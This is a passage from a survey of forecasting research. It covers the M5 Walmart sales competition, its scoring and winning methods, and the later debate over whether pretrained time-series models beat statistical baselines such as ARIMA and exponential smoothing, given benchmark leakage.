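Like MASE, RMSSE compares a forecast's errors with those of a naive forecast over the sales history, but it squares them first. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, which minimise squared errors, whereas a forecast of zero can minimise absolute errors. The history starts with a product's first sale, so the days before its introduction don't count.

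The final score is a weighted sum over all the series. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, write the weights as

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}} ,$$

with dollar sales taken from the last 28 days of the history. Each sale belongs to exactly one series at every level, so the weights at each level add up to 1/12. The top level has only one series, the total sales of all products in all stores, and it has as much weight as the 30,490 product-store series put together. The nine highest levels contain 1 + 3 + 10 + 3 + 7 + 9 + 21 + 30 + 70 = 154 series. These are about 0.4% of all the series, but they have 75% of the weight.

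### Results

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with a score of 0.520. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks scored 0.671, so Im's error was 22.4% lower. This benchmark fitted an automatically chosen exponential-smoothing model to each product-store series and summed the forecasts, which is called a bottom-up approach. Matthias Anderer came second. Jeon and Seong came third with neural networks, which they describe in *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting* (2022). The table gives the scores at each level, taken from the 2020 paper by Makridakis and colleagues.

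| Sales by | Series | Im | Anderer | Jeon and Seong | Exponential smoothing, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.426 |
| State | 3 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.514 |
| Store | 10 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.580 |
| Category | 3 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.478 |
| Department | 7 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.397 | 0.557 |
| State and category | 9 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.405 | 0.577 |
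| State and department | 21 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.496 | 0.654 |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.643 |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.728 |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 | 1.012 |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.917 | 0.969 |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.915 |
| Overall score | 42,840 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.671 |

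Im's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales but only 3.4% lower for single products in single stores. About 94% of Im's overall lead came from the 154 series at the nine highest levels of aggregation.

Random fluctuations in the sales of individual products largely cancel out in totals over thousands of products, but errors that many products share, such as underestimating sales on a holiday weekend, do not. Models that captured shared influences well therefore improved accuracy most on the totals. Most of the daily variation in a product's sales at a single store is random, so even a much better model can reduce the error only slightly.

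The organisers also ranked the entries on each series and averaged the ranks without weights. Among the top 50 teams, Jeon and Seong came 6th by this measure, Im came 13th and Anderer came 47th. The exponential-smoothing benchmark had a better average rank than Anderer. In M4, by contrast, the five most accurate entries also had the five best average ranks.

The order of the leading teams is uncertain even on the official score. Hewamalage and colleagues repeatedly split the product-store series into two random halves and found that the top five teams' rankings in the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.29. They still thought that broader conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, were likely to hold.

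### The two leading entries

Im trained LightGBM models for each of the 10 stores, each of the 30 combinations of store and category, and each of the 70 combinations of store and department. Each model had two versions, one that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and one that did not, for a total of 220 models. The inputs included past sales, prices, dates and events. The forecast for each product in each store was the average of the forecasts from the six models that covered it.

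Im tested the models on the last four 28-day periods of the history, measuring both the average error and how much the errors varied. The versions that reused their own forecasts were more accurate on average but less stable than those that didn't, so Im kept both kinds.

To cope with the many zeros, Im trained the models with an error function based on the Tweedie distribution, which allows for many exact zeros and occasional large values. Nasios and Vogklis also used this function. For a true value $y$, a forecast $f$ and a constant $p$ between 1 and 2, it is

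$$-\,y\,\frac{f^{1-p}}{1-p} + \frac{f^{2-p}}{2-p} , \qquad \text{with slope} \quad f^{-p}(f - y) .$$

The slope averages zero when $f$ equals the average of $y$, so the best forecast is average sales, as with squared errors. The factor $f^{-p}$ gives an error of a given size less weight for products that sell in large numbers, where large errors are normal.

In *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, Wellens, Udenio and Boute trace Im's method to a program that another participant shared on Kaggle during the contest. Im's version contained 660,000 decision trees, compared with 500 in the organisers' random forest for all series. Wellens and colleagues calculate that Walmart would need 231,000 such models to cover its 10,500 stores.

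Anderer trained one LightGBM model per store on prices and calendar information, without past sales. To capture the trend, Anderer forecast the 24 series at the five highest levels with N-BEATS, the pure network that had beaten Smyl's hybrid on the M4 data. Anderer then scaled the LightGBM forecasts with five multipliers based on the N-BEATS forecasts and averaged the results. Of the top 50 teams, Anderer had the lowest error for states, categories and departments, all of which N-BEATS had forecast. For single products, Anderer's error was higher than the benchmark's. These results suggest that N-BEATS also worked well on a hidden holdout, though LightGBM contributed to every forecast.

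### DeepAR and the third-placed entry

Jeon and Seong used no decision trees. They averaged 43 recurrent networks based on a design introduced in *DeepAR* (2017). DeepAR is a global LSTM network. For series $i$ on day $t$, the network combines its memory of earlier days with the previous day's value and the covariates $x_{i,t}$, such as the weekday and the price:

$$h_{i,t} = \text{LSTM}\!\left(h_{i,t-1},\; y_{i,t-1},\; x_{i,t}\right) .$$

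From the updated memory, the network calculates a probability distribution for the day's sales instead of a single number. For sales counts it uses the negative binomial distribution, which covers zero and the positive whole numbers and has one parameter for the mean, $\mu$, and another for the spread, $\alpha$. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed sales as probable as possible, by maximising

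$$\sum_i \sum_t \log P\!\left(y_{i,t} \mid \mu_{i,t}, \alpha_{i,t}\right) .$$

To forecast, the program draws a random value from the distribution for the first day and feeds it back in as if it were the observed value. It does the same for each following day to the end of the horizon, then repeats the process until it has 200 paths. The average of these paths can serve as a point forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

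A network shared by many series also has to handle products that sell once a week and products that sell hundreds of units a day. DeepAR divides each series by a scale factor $\nu_i$, which is 1 plus the average of its history, and multiplies the forecast mean by the same factor:

$$\mu_{i,t} = \nu_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{o_{i,t}}\right) ,$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the raw output of the network. A product that sells 4 units a day on average has a scale factor of 5. If the raw output is 0, the mean is $5 \times 0.69$, or about 3.5 units. The program also picks training examples with a probability proportional to the scale factor. Otherwise the network would rarely see the few products with very high sales.

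On 39,700 series of weekly sales at Amazon, DeepAR had 23% lower error than the strongest earlier method, while ETS was 7% worse than that method. A similar recurrent network without DeepAR's scaling and weighted choice of examples was 17% worse, so these steps mattered a great deal.

DeepAR receives the true previous value during training but its own random draws when it forecasts. The DeepAR paper reports no harm from this mismatch, but Jeon and Seong removed it because Walmart's sales were so irregular. They gave the network its own random draws during training as well. They also used a Tweedie distribution and 100 inputs. Their 43 networks were versions of 12 models, saved at different points in training. They chose these versions by testing them on the last fourteen 28-day periods of the history, whereas Im and Anderer had used four.

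The networks scored 0.536, the same as the fourth- and fifth-placed teams, which both used LightGBM. The networks also beat Im at all three levels that separate individual products, and had the lowest errors of the top 50 teams at two of them. They might have won if the rules had given the product levels more weight.

Nasios and Vogklis, who came 21st, trained two kinds of LightGBM model and two kinds of feed-forward network for the same contest. Over three test periods, the LightGBM models had average errors of 0.589 and 0.602, and the networks 0.679 and 0.667. But according to their paper, the training data for the first period included nearly all of the test days. Unless this is a misprint, only the other two periods are a fair test. Over those two, the LightGBM models averaged 0.65 and 0.67, both networks averaged 0.66, and a weighted combination of all four averaged 0.56. The trees and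 networks seem to have been about equally accurate for this team, and combining them reduced the error far more than picking the best single model would have.

### The organisers' networks and ARIMA models

The organisers tested two much simpler kinds of network as benchmarks, each with 28 hidden nodes and the last 14 days of sales as inputs. For the first, they trained ten networks on each series and took the median of their forecasts. For the second, they trained a single network on three windows from every product-store series, about 91,000 examples, and added two inputs that describe how irregular the sales are. Neither benchmark used prices or dates.

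| Method | Total sales | Product and store | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down, with covariates | 0.350 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA, top-down, with covariates | 0.374 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
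| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Network fitted across series | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Networks fitted per series | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Naive | 1.967 | 1.253 | 1.752 |

Both networks were clearly less accurate than exponential smoothing overall, and training across series improved the score only from 0.977 to 0.961. But on single products in single stores, the network trained across series was almost as accurate as the best benchmark. It fell behind on the totals, where it did little better than simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonal term. It had probably missed most of the weekly pattern, which is weak in a product that sells every few days but very strong in total sales.

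ARIMA had the same weakness when the organisers fitted it to each product-store series and summed the forecasts. It did better top-down, when they fitted it to total sales and divided the forecast among the products according to their shares over the last 28 days. Adding two covariates, the number of states that allowed SNAP purchases on the day and an indicator for special events, reduced its error by another 13%, to 0.691. The same covariates improved top-down exponential smoothing by only 6%, so the gap between the two methods nearly closed.

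The best benchmark used no covariates. A statistical benchmark that forecast each product-store series separately and used prices and events would have been a closer match for Im's method, but the organisers had none. Im's 22.4% lead therefore comes from both LightGBM and the use of more information.

Makridakis and colleagues also cited the benchmarks as evidence for combining forecasts, because the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA had done better than either method alone. This was true of the average ranks but not of the official score (lower is better), on which the bottom-up average got 0.723 and exponential smoothing alone got 0.671.

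### The dispute over the results

The organisers called M5 the first M competition in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and significantly more accurate than every statistical benchmark. They defended the weighting by arguing that a retailer cares most about the series that bring in the most money. They also argued that small gains in accuracy can reduce stock considerably, though they had no data on Walmart's costs.

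The organizers had descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 entries, so they could not have known that all the top methods were pure machine learning, as they claimed. At least one of the 17 was not, since the team that came 16th chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter for each series. Still, all five prize winners relied on LightGBM or neural networks, and each beat the best benchmark by more than 20%.

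Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, thought the organisers had paid too little attention to the success of simple methods. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) noted that only 7.5% of the teams beat the bottom-up exponential smoothing benchmark. He suggested, as a provocation, that forecasters could use this figure as a rough estimate of their own chance of beating it. Im had a lower squared error than the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, and the benchmark beat all five prize winners on 19.3%. Anderer beat the benchmark on 6.7%, which Kolassa attributed partly to Anderer submitting only whole numbers.

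The 7.5% figure is a poor estimate of what a serious attempt can achieve. Most teams made only one submission, and 2,841 of the 5,507 teams did not beat the naive forecast. Some teams also chose the wrong submission for the final scoring. If each team's best submission had counted, 12.2% would have beaten exponential smoothing. Kolassa accepted that many teams may have lost interest, but replied that this showed how much work it takes to beat a simple benchmark. His figure of 58.5% is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the winner and fits the small gains at product level.

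Kolassa also doubted that Walmart was typical of retailers. It keeps its prices low all year and runs few promotions, so its sales have fewer sudden jumps and are easier to forecast with exponential smoothing. Most retailers depend on promotions, and he expected more complex methods to have a clearer advantage for them. This criticism implies that M5 may have understated the benefits of machine learning. Theodorou and colleagues found that sales at a large Greek supermarket chain resembled the M5 series, as Favorita's did. But similar sales patterns do not show that promotions would be equally easy to forecast.

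Even a real gain in accuracy may not change what a store orders. Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells 3 units a week and that the store must order in packs of 8. If the shelf is empty, forecasts of 4 and 6 both lead to an order of one pack. Of 929 products at a European retailer he worked with, only 18% came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12. The organisers' evidence that better forecasts reduce stock came partly from monthly drug sales and aircraft spare parts, and Kolassa argues that it does not apply to supermarkets.

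### The uncertainty contest

In a parallel contest, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, describe, teams forecast a range of possible sales for the same 42,840 series. They submitted nine quantiles for each series and day: the median and the limits of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. A quantile forecast $q$ for probability $u$ is a level that sales should stay at or below with that probability. The error measure was the pinball loss, scaled and weighted much like WRMSSE:

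$$\begin{cases} u\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-u)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

The scoring penalizes a forecast of the 97.5% quantile 39 times as much for each unit by which sales exceed it as for each unit by which they fall short. Such a forecast matters to a store that wants to avoid running out of stock, because it cannot work out from average sales alone how much extra to keep.

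A carefully designed statistical model could still compete with machine learning in M5. A state-space model, a relative of exponential smoothing, came sixth of 909 with an error of 0.162, according to *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021). The winning team's error was 0.154 and the runner-up's was 0.159. The state-space model had the lowest error of all at the product-store level, which matters most for restocking shelves, and it beat the organisers' exponential-smoothing and ARIMA benchmarks at every level.

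Kolassa questioned the contest's benchmarks because they assumed normally distributed errors, which can produce forecasts of fractional or negative sales. He tested six simple methods designed for counts and found them competitive with the top 50 teams at the product-store level. The best of them used the quantiles of a product's past sales on the same weekday. To his surprise, the organisers' ARIMA benchmark appeared to do even better, although it did not account for sales being whole numbers. He concluded that the contest's results held up against more suitable benchmarks.

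## Pretrained forecasting models on public benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

The networks that did well in M4 and M5 had to train on the contest's own series before forecasting them. Since about 2023, researchers have also built networks that train once, on a large mixture of datasets, and then forecast new series without further training. Forecasters call this zero-shot use and the networks pretrained forecasting models or time-series foundation models. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) count 22 such models published at the leading machine-learning venues.

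Users give a pretrained model the history of a series and get back a forecast, much as they would with an automatic ARIMA program. But the ARIMA program estimates its coefficients from that history, while the pretrained model's weights don't change.

### How the models work

TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, is a transformer with about 330 million weights. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe how it turns a history into a forecast:

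1. The program rescales the series and removes a linear trend if the trend is strong.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Eight years of monthly data make three patches. Two years fill only part of one, so the program pads the rest and tells the network to ignore the padding.
3. The patches pass through 20 layers. Some layers combine each patch with earlier ones from the same series. Others combine patches from different series, which is how the model can use covariates.
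4. The network produces the whole forecast in one pass, in output patches of 64 steps. For each step it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the middle one serves as the point forecast.

Patches greatly reduce computation. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values but only 274 patches, and because a transformer compares its inputs in pairs, the number of comparisons falls about a thousandfold.

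TimesFM-3 was trained on more than a trillion values from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and synthetic series, which a program generates from formulas. Synthetic series are easy to produce and can include patterns that are rare in public data, such as sudden level shifts. The training program hides a stretch of each series and adjusts the network's weights to improve the forecast of the hidden values.

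The French company Mistral released a newer model, Timestral, on 15 October 2026 in four sizes, from 5 to 209 million weights. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest takes 140 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor to forecast one day from three weeks of 15-minute data, and the smallest takes 10 milliseconds. Using a pretrained model therefore takes far less time than the deep ensembles in the M3 follow-up study, which took two weeks. Most of the computation is in the training, which the developer has already done.

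### GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME

Developers mostly compare their models on three public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 test cases from seven domains, and Red Hat Research Quarterly calls it the field's de facto leaderboard. The second, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third, TIME, which has 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

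All three express a model's error relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast. On GIFT-Eval and TIME, the overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios over $N$ tasks:

$$\text{score} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{error of the model on task } i}{\text{error of seasonal naive on task } i} \right)^{1/N} .$$

A model with half the benchmark's error on one task and twice its error on another scores 1. An ordinary average of the two ratios would give 1.25.

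The error is either MASE, for point forecasts, or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for the whole range of possible values. CRPS builds on the pinball loss from M5's uncertainty contest. If $q_u$ is the forecast quantile for probability $u$ and $L_u$ its pinball loss when the true value is $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = 2 \int_0^1 L_u(y, q_u)\, du .$$

In practice, benchmarks average the loss over a few quantiles. Suppose the true value is 110 and a model gives 80, 100 and 120 as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The three losses are 3, 5 and 1, so the average is 3, which is doubled to give a score of 6. A model that puts all three quantiles at 100 scores 10, the same as its absolute error. A model that gives 40, 100 and 160 scores 11.3. CRPS therefore penalises forecast ranges that are too narrow or too wide.

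The main figure on fev-bench is a skill score, where higher is better. It is one minus the average ratio of the model's error to the seasonal naive forecast's, using a similar quantile-based error. A skill of 48.7% means the model's typical error is 51.3% of the seasonal naive forecast's.

### The leaders in autumn 2026

The table shows leading models as listed in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026). The company built t0-beta, so it is comparing its own model with its competitors' models. The LightGBM and Theta rows come from *A Foundation Model for Univariate Time Series Forecasting*, which describes another pretrained model and reprints fev-bench scores. A dash means neither source gives a score.

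| Model | Developer | Weights (millions) | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | IBM | 385 | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | Datadog | 2,450 | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 82.5 | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
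| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 | – | – | 47.3% |
| LightGBM | | | – | – | 21% |
| Automatic Theta | | | – | – | 5% |
| Seasonal naive | | | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Mistral reports that Timestral has since taken first place on all three benchmarks. Six weeks earlier, Google Research's *TimesFM-3* had also announced a clear lead on the major benchmarks. In May, Datadog's *Toto 2.0* (2026) reported the top three places on TIME, with a best CRPS of 0.532. The developers reported all these rankings themselves.

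Model size seems to matter little among the leaders. TiRex-2 has about a thirtieth as many weights as the largest Toto model but comes within half a percent of its score on GIFT-Eval.

The pretrained models beat Theta by a very wide margin on fev-bench. Part of the gap may arise because Theta can't use the covariates that 42 of the tasks provide, and because the score covers the full range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also include automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing as baselines, but the announcements by Mistral and The Forecasting Company leave them out, so readers can't tell how much the leading pretrained model beats a good statistical method.

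### Leakage

A zero-shot test is fair only if the model has not trained on the test data. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on the 22 models and found that all but 6% had been used to train at least one of them. Teams often tested their models on data that other teams had used for training. For example, two models were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

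Developers can miss such overlaps because the same data circulate under several names. One collection of electricity records appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Other copies differ in scale or frequency. In documented cases, leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

Meyer and colleagues also describe an indirect form, in which a model trains on other series from the test period. They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which two models forecast metro ridership without training on it. One model trained on bus, road and train data that ended before the test period, and its average error was 439. The other trained on the same kinds of data through the end of the test period, which a real forecaster would not have had, and its average error was 248, or 43% lower.

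Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the metro, which made leakage easy. Meyer and colleagues therefore tested a case in which few of the training series were related to the target. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. The average error up to 1 May was about 217 points when the seven indices were cut off in December 2019, and about 190 when they ran through 2020. The model trained on the longer indices did better in eight of ten runs, but its modest advantage disappeared after the crash. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in the commercial models, which train on far more series.

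They conclude that a clean test needs new data and that every test value must be later than the last training value of every model compared. Most public benchmarks meet neither condition.

### Weak statistical baselines

Christoph Bergmeir, a forecasting researcher, raised a different objection in *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped* (2024). *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) summarises his objection as being that papers on pretrained models often use poorly implemented statistical methods, select them to suit the result, or leave out the averaging that made those methods strong in competitions. In a 2024 talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir also argued that training on ever more data does not always help and that poor evaluation can hide this.

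Ebrahim and El-Kotory found by accident how much the implementation of exponential smoothing can affect a comparison. They ran automatic exponential smoothing on simulated seasonal series of 96 months in two widely used programs. The average MASE was 2.41 in the first program and 1.04 in the second, because the first had set the seasonal smoothing weight close to zero. TimesFM-3 scored 1.12 on the same series, so its error was less than half that of the first program but slightly higher than that of the second.

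Comparing the leading models with a seasonal naive forecast can also make their gains look large. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that TimesFM-3 had 29% less error than the seasonal naive forecast, while automatic ARIMA had 28% less.

In August 2026, Hyndman drew on both objections. He considered pretrained models a real change in how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can replace thousands of separately fitted ones, but "not yet a demonstrated shift in how *accurate* forecasts are in general". He advised organisations to test the models on their own data against well-implemented statistical methods, using several cut-off dates, and to consider computing costs and dependence on a supplier.

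Other reviewers have also found the evidence mixed. *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models*, the summary of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, notes that pretrained models do better on GIFT-Eval, but statistical models beat deep networks on single series in a second benchmark, and networks trained on each dataset match pretrained ones in a third. Ross, in *On foundation models for time series*, thinks pretrained models are useful, particularly for series with complex cycles or changing behaviour that simpler models can't capture.

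### A test against ARIMA, smoothing and their average

Ebrahim and El-Kotory's M4 test, from October 2026, directly addresses the complaint about baselines. They scored five pretrained models on M4's official holdout alongside automatic statistical methods, a plain average of three of those methods, and the best entries of 2018. They also repeated the test with only the last 24 or 48 months of each history.

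| Method | OWA, full history | MASE, last 24 months | MASE, last 48 months | MASE, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.855 | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA | 0.891 | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| ETS | 0.900 | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
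| Theta | 0.926 | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With long histories, four of the five pretrained models beat every individual statistical method but were almost level with the average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts. The fifth, Chronos-Bolt, had an OWA of 0.900, behind ARIMA and level with ETS. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's 2018 submission, which took the median of forecasts from four statistical programs, scored 0.858 on the same series. Four M4 entries, led by FFORMA at 0.831, beat every pretrained model.

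TiRex and TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage with only two years of data. ARIMA and ETS then have just two examples of each calendar month from which to estimate a seasonal pattern. A pretrained model has already trained on many seasonal series, so it needs less data from the series it is forecasting.

Leakage could have helped the pretrained models here, because M4 has been public since 2018. The documented training data for TimesFM-3 exclude M4's monthly series, but its synthetic data are not fully described. The original Chronos models were trained on M4's monthly histories, but not on the holdout.

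### Data newer than the models

TIME was one attempt to reduce leakage. Qiao and colleagues collected its data from government portals, companies and other sources, removed series that looked like pure noise, and set horizons to suit each use. Of the 12 pretrained models they tested, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were the most accurate, and newer versions generally beat older ones from the same developer. They took this as evidence that the models had improved rather than just adapted to the old benchmarks. But the only other method they tested was the seasonal naive forecast. They also found that the ranking changed when they averaged over individual series instead of tasks, and that a nearly flat forecast could have a good MASE while missing every spike.

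Once test data are public, later models may be trained on them. *TS-Arena* (2025) therefore requires forecasts before the true values exist. In each round, a model receives the last 1,000 values of some series and must submit its forecasts before the next value arrives. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) similarly evaluates forecasts only on future data.

TS-Arena's first published results come from a replay of 2025 on 186 electricity series from Germany, Finland and the United States, in which each model entered only after its release. The base version of Chronos-Bolt, released by Amazon in November 2024, took part in nearly all of the roughly 5,000 rounds. Its average error (MASE) was 0.723, 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975, on data that could not have been in its training set. This is good evidence that pretrained models can forecast well without leakage, but it doesn't show that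 they beat ARIMA or exponential smoothing, because TS-Arena's only statistical baselines are naive forecasts and simple averages.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory did include those methods in a smaller test on recent data. They forecast 101 monthly US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 20 years of data. The forecast period comes after the documented training data of TimesFM-3, which end in 2023.

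| Method | Average MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.540 |
| TiRex | 0.556 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 |

The differences between these methods are not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 did badly on a few series where it extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024. Its median MASE was close to ARIMA's, at 0.426 against 0.411. The test covers one kind of data over one 18-month period, and many economic series move together, so it provides fewer than 101 independent comparisons. Still, the results give no evidence that the large leads on public benchmarks carry over to national economic data.

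### Simulated series

Simulated series also avoid leakage, because they didn't exist when the models were trained. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated 7,200 series from nine processes, at four lengths from 24 to 200 values, and forecast 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and ARIMA in 10.

The two methods differed more in their worst results. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. ARIMA's was 2.22 times the best in one case, where it had only two years of strongly seasonal data and fitted no seasonal pattern. With at least four years of the same data, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. ARIMA had an advantage there because an ARIMA process had generated the series and the program was given the 12-month season length. The worst results of the other four pretrained models were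 about as bad as ARIMA's or worse.

TimesFM-3 also lost its safety advantage at long horizons. On series that had grown and then levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, while the true values stayed flat. Two other pretrained models made the same kind of mistake. For simulated products with many days of zero sales, TimesFM-3's forecast range was no better than the spread of each product's past sales. Each day's sales were independent of the day before, so there was little to learn from their order.

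### Simple trends and leading indicators

In *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues tested three pretrained models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on 28 kinds of artificial series, many of them so regular that a person could continue them by eye. The models forecast many of these well but had trouble with exponential growth. Across trends and regular waves, their forecasts tended to stay too close to the historical average and to move only about half as much as the true series.

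The models also received a leading indicator, a second series that showed the target series' values in advance. Copying it would have produced a nearly perfect forecast. On random walks, Chronos-2's error relative to a naive forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 with the indicator.

Two further tests used real data. In one, the models forecast the flow of the Delaware River using readings from a gauge 100 miles away, with a lag of about 14 hours between the two locations. In the other, they forecast Nvidia's share price and were given the future price as the indicator. Both tests compared the models with DLinear, a linear model with 840 weights that was trained on each dataset. The table gives MASE.

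| | Without indicator | With indicator |
|---|---|---|
| River, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| River, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Shares, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| Shares, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

On the river data, Chronos-2 ended up level with DLinear because it had forecast better before the indicator was added. The share-price test is artificial, since tomorrow's price is not available in practice, but it shows most clearly that Chronos-2 hardly used the second series. In these tests, the models saw the indicators only up to the present. The results do not contradict the models' good results on fev-bench tasks with covariates, some of which, such as planned promotions, are known in advance.

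Further training on growth curves reduced Chronos-2's errors on them by more than half, so its design does not rule out exponential forecasts. Training it on all 28 kinds at once improved its scores by only a few percent. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the design, but accept that longer training might remove it.

*Dynamical Parameters* (2026) reports that in three other pretrained models, the forecast changed in the wrong direction when the slope of a straight-line trend changed. The networks' internal values were enough to identify 87% to 96% of trending series correctly, but the part of the network that produces the forecast did not use this information properly. TimesFM-3, which removes strong trends before forecasting, did not have this problem.

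### A network trained to do exponential smoothing

In *The Simulacrum* (2026), Pablo Montero-Manso, who had led the FFORMA team in M4, and Marcel Scharth trained a network only on series simulated from exponential-smoothing models with random smoothing weights. The network learned to forecast each series directly by minimizing squared error, without first estimating its smoothing weights.

They scored it on the 1,001 series of the 1982 competition. The table gives the median percentage error at several horizons. "Seasonally adjusted Holt" is Holt's method applied after removing the seasonal pattern, and the six-method average is the simple average from the original study.

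| Method | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on simulations | 4.3% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Average of six methods (1982) | 4.2% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| Holt-Winters | 4.4% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Seasonally adjusted Holt | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Naive 2 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 5.2% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

The network beat all 21 original methods in the comparison on average over the horizons. It also beat Chronos-2, whose one-step-ahead forecasts were less accurate than Naive 2's. This was not a blind test, because the holdout had been public for four decades and Montero-Manso and Scharth adapted their simulations to the competition's yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

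The network had an average percentage error of 17.33%, lower than any of five conventional ways of fitting exponential smoothing to the same series. Their errors ranged from 17.63% to 19.08%, and the standard one, maximum likelihood, had 18.55%. The network did better even though it had learned only the simpler, additive models in the exponential smoothing family. Exponential smoothing therefore seems to lose some accuracy on short series because programs fit it imperfectly, and a network can recover part of that loss without a more complicated model of the data. In the simulations, the network needed more training examples to beat maximum likelihood on longer series, and the two were about equally accurate on very long ones.

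## Why neural networks began to win

The one neural network in M3 finished behind Theta in 2000. In 2022, an ensemble of deep networks beat Theta on the same 3,003 series, without longer histories or added data on prices or promotions. The holdout was public by then, but most of the improvement probably came from how researchers built and trained the networks.

Forecasters have offered many explanations for the networks' success: training on many series at once (global training), longer series, covariates, built-in smoothing or seasonal adjustment, averaging forecasts, a training loss matched to the contest's score, better software and more skilled entrants. Most winning entries had several of these advantages, so the contest results alone don't show how much each one contributed. Global training has the best support, because it has a theory behind it and researchers have tested it separately.

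### How one model can replace thousands

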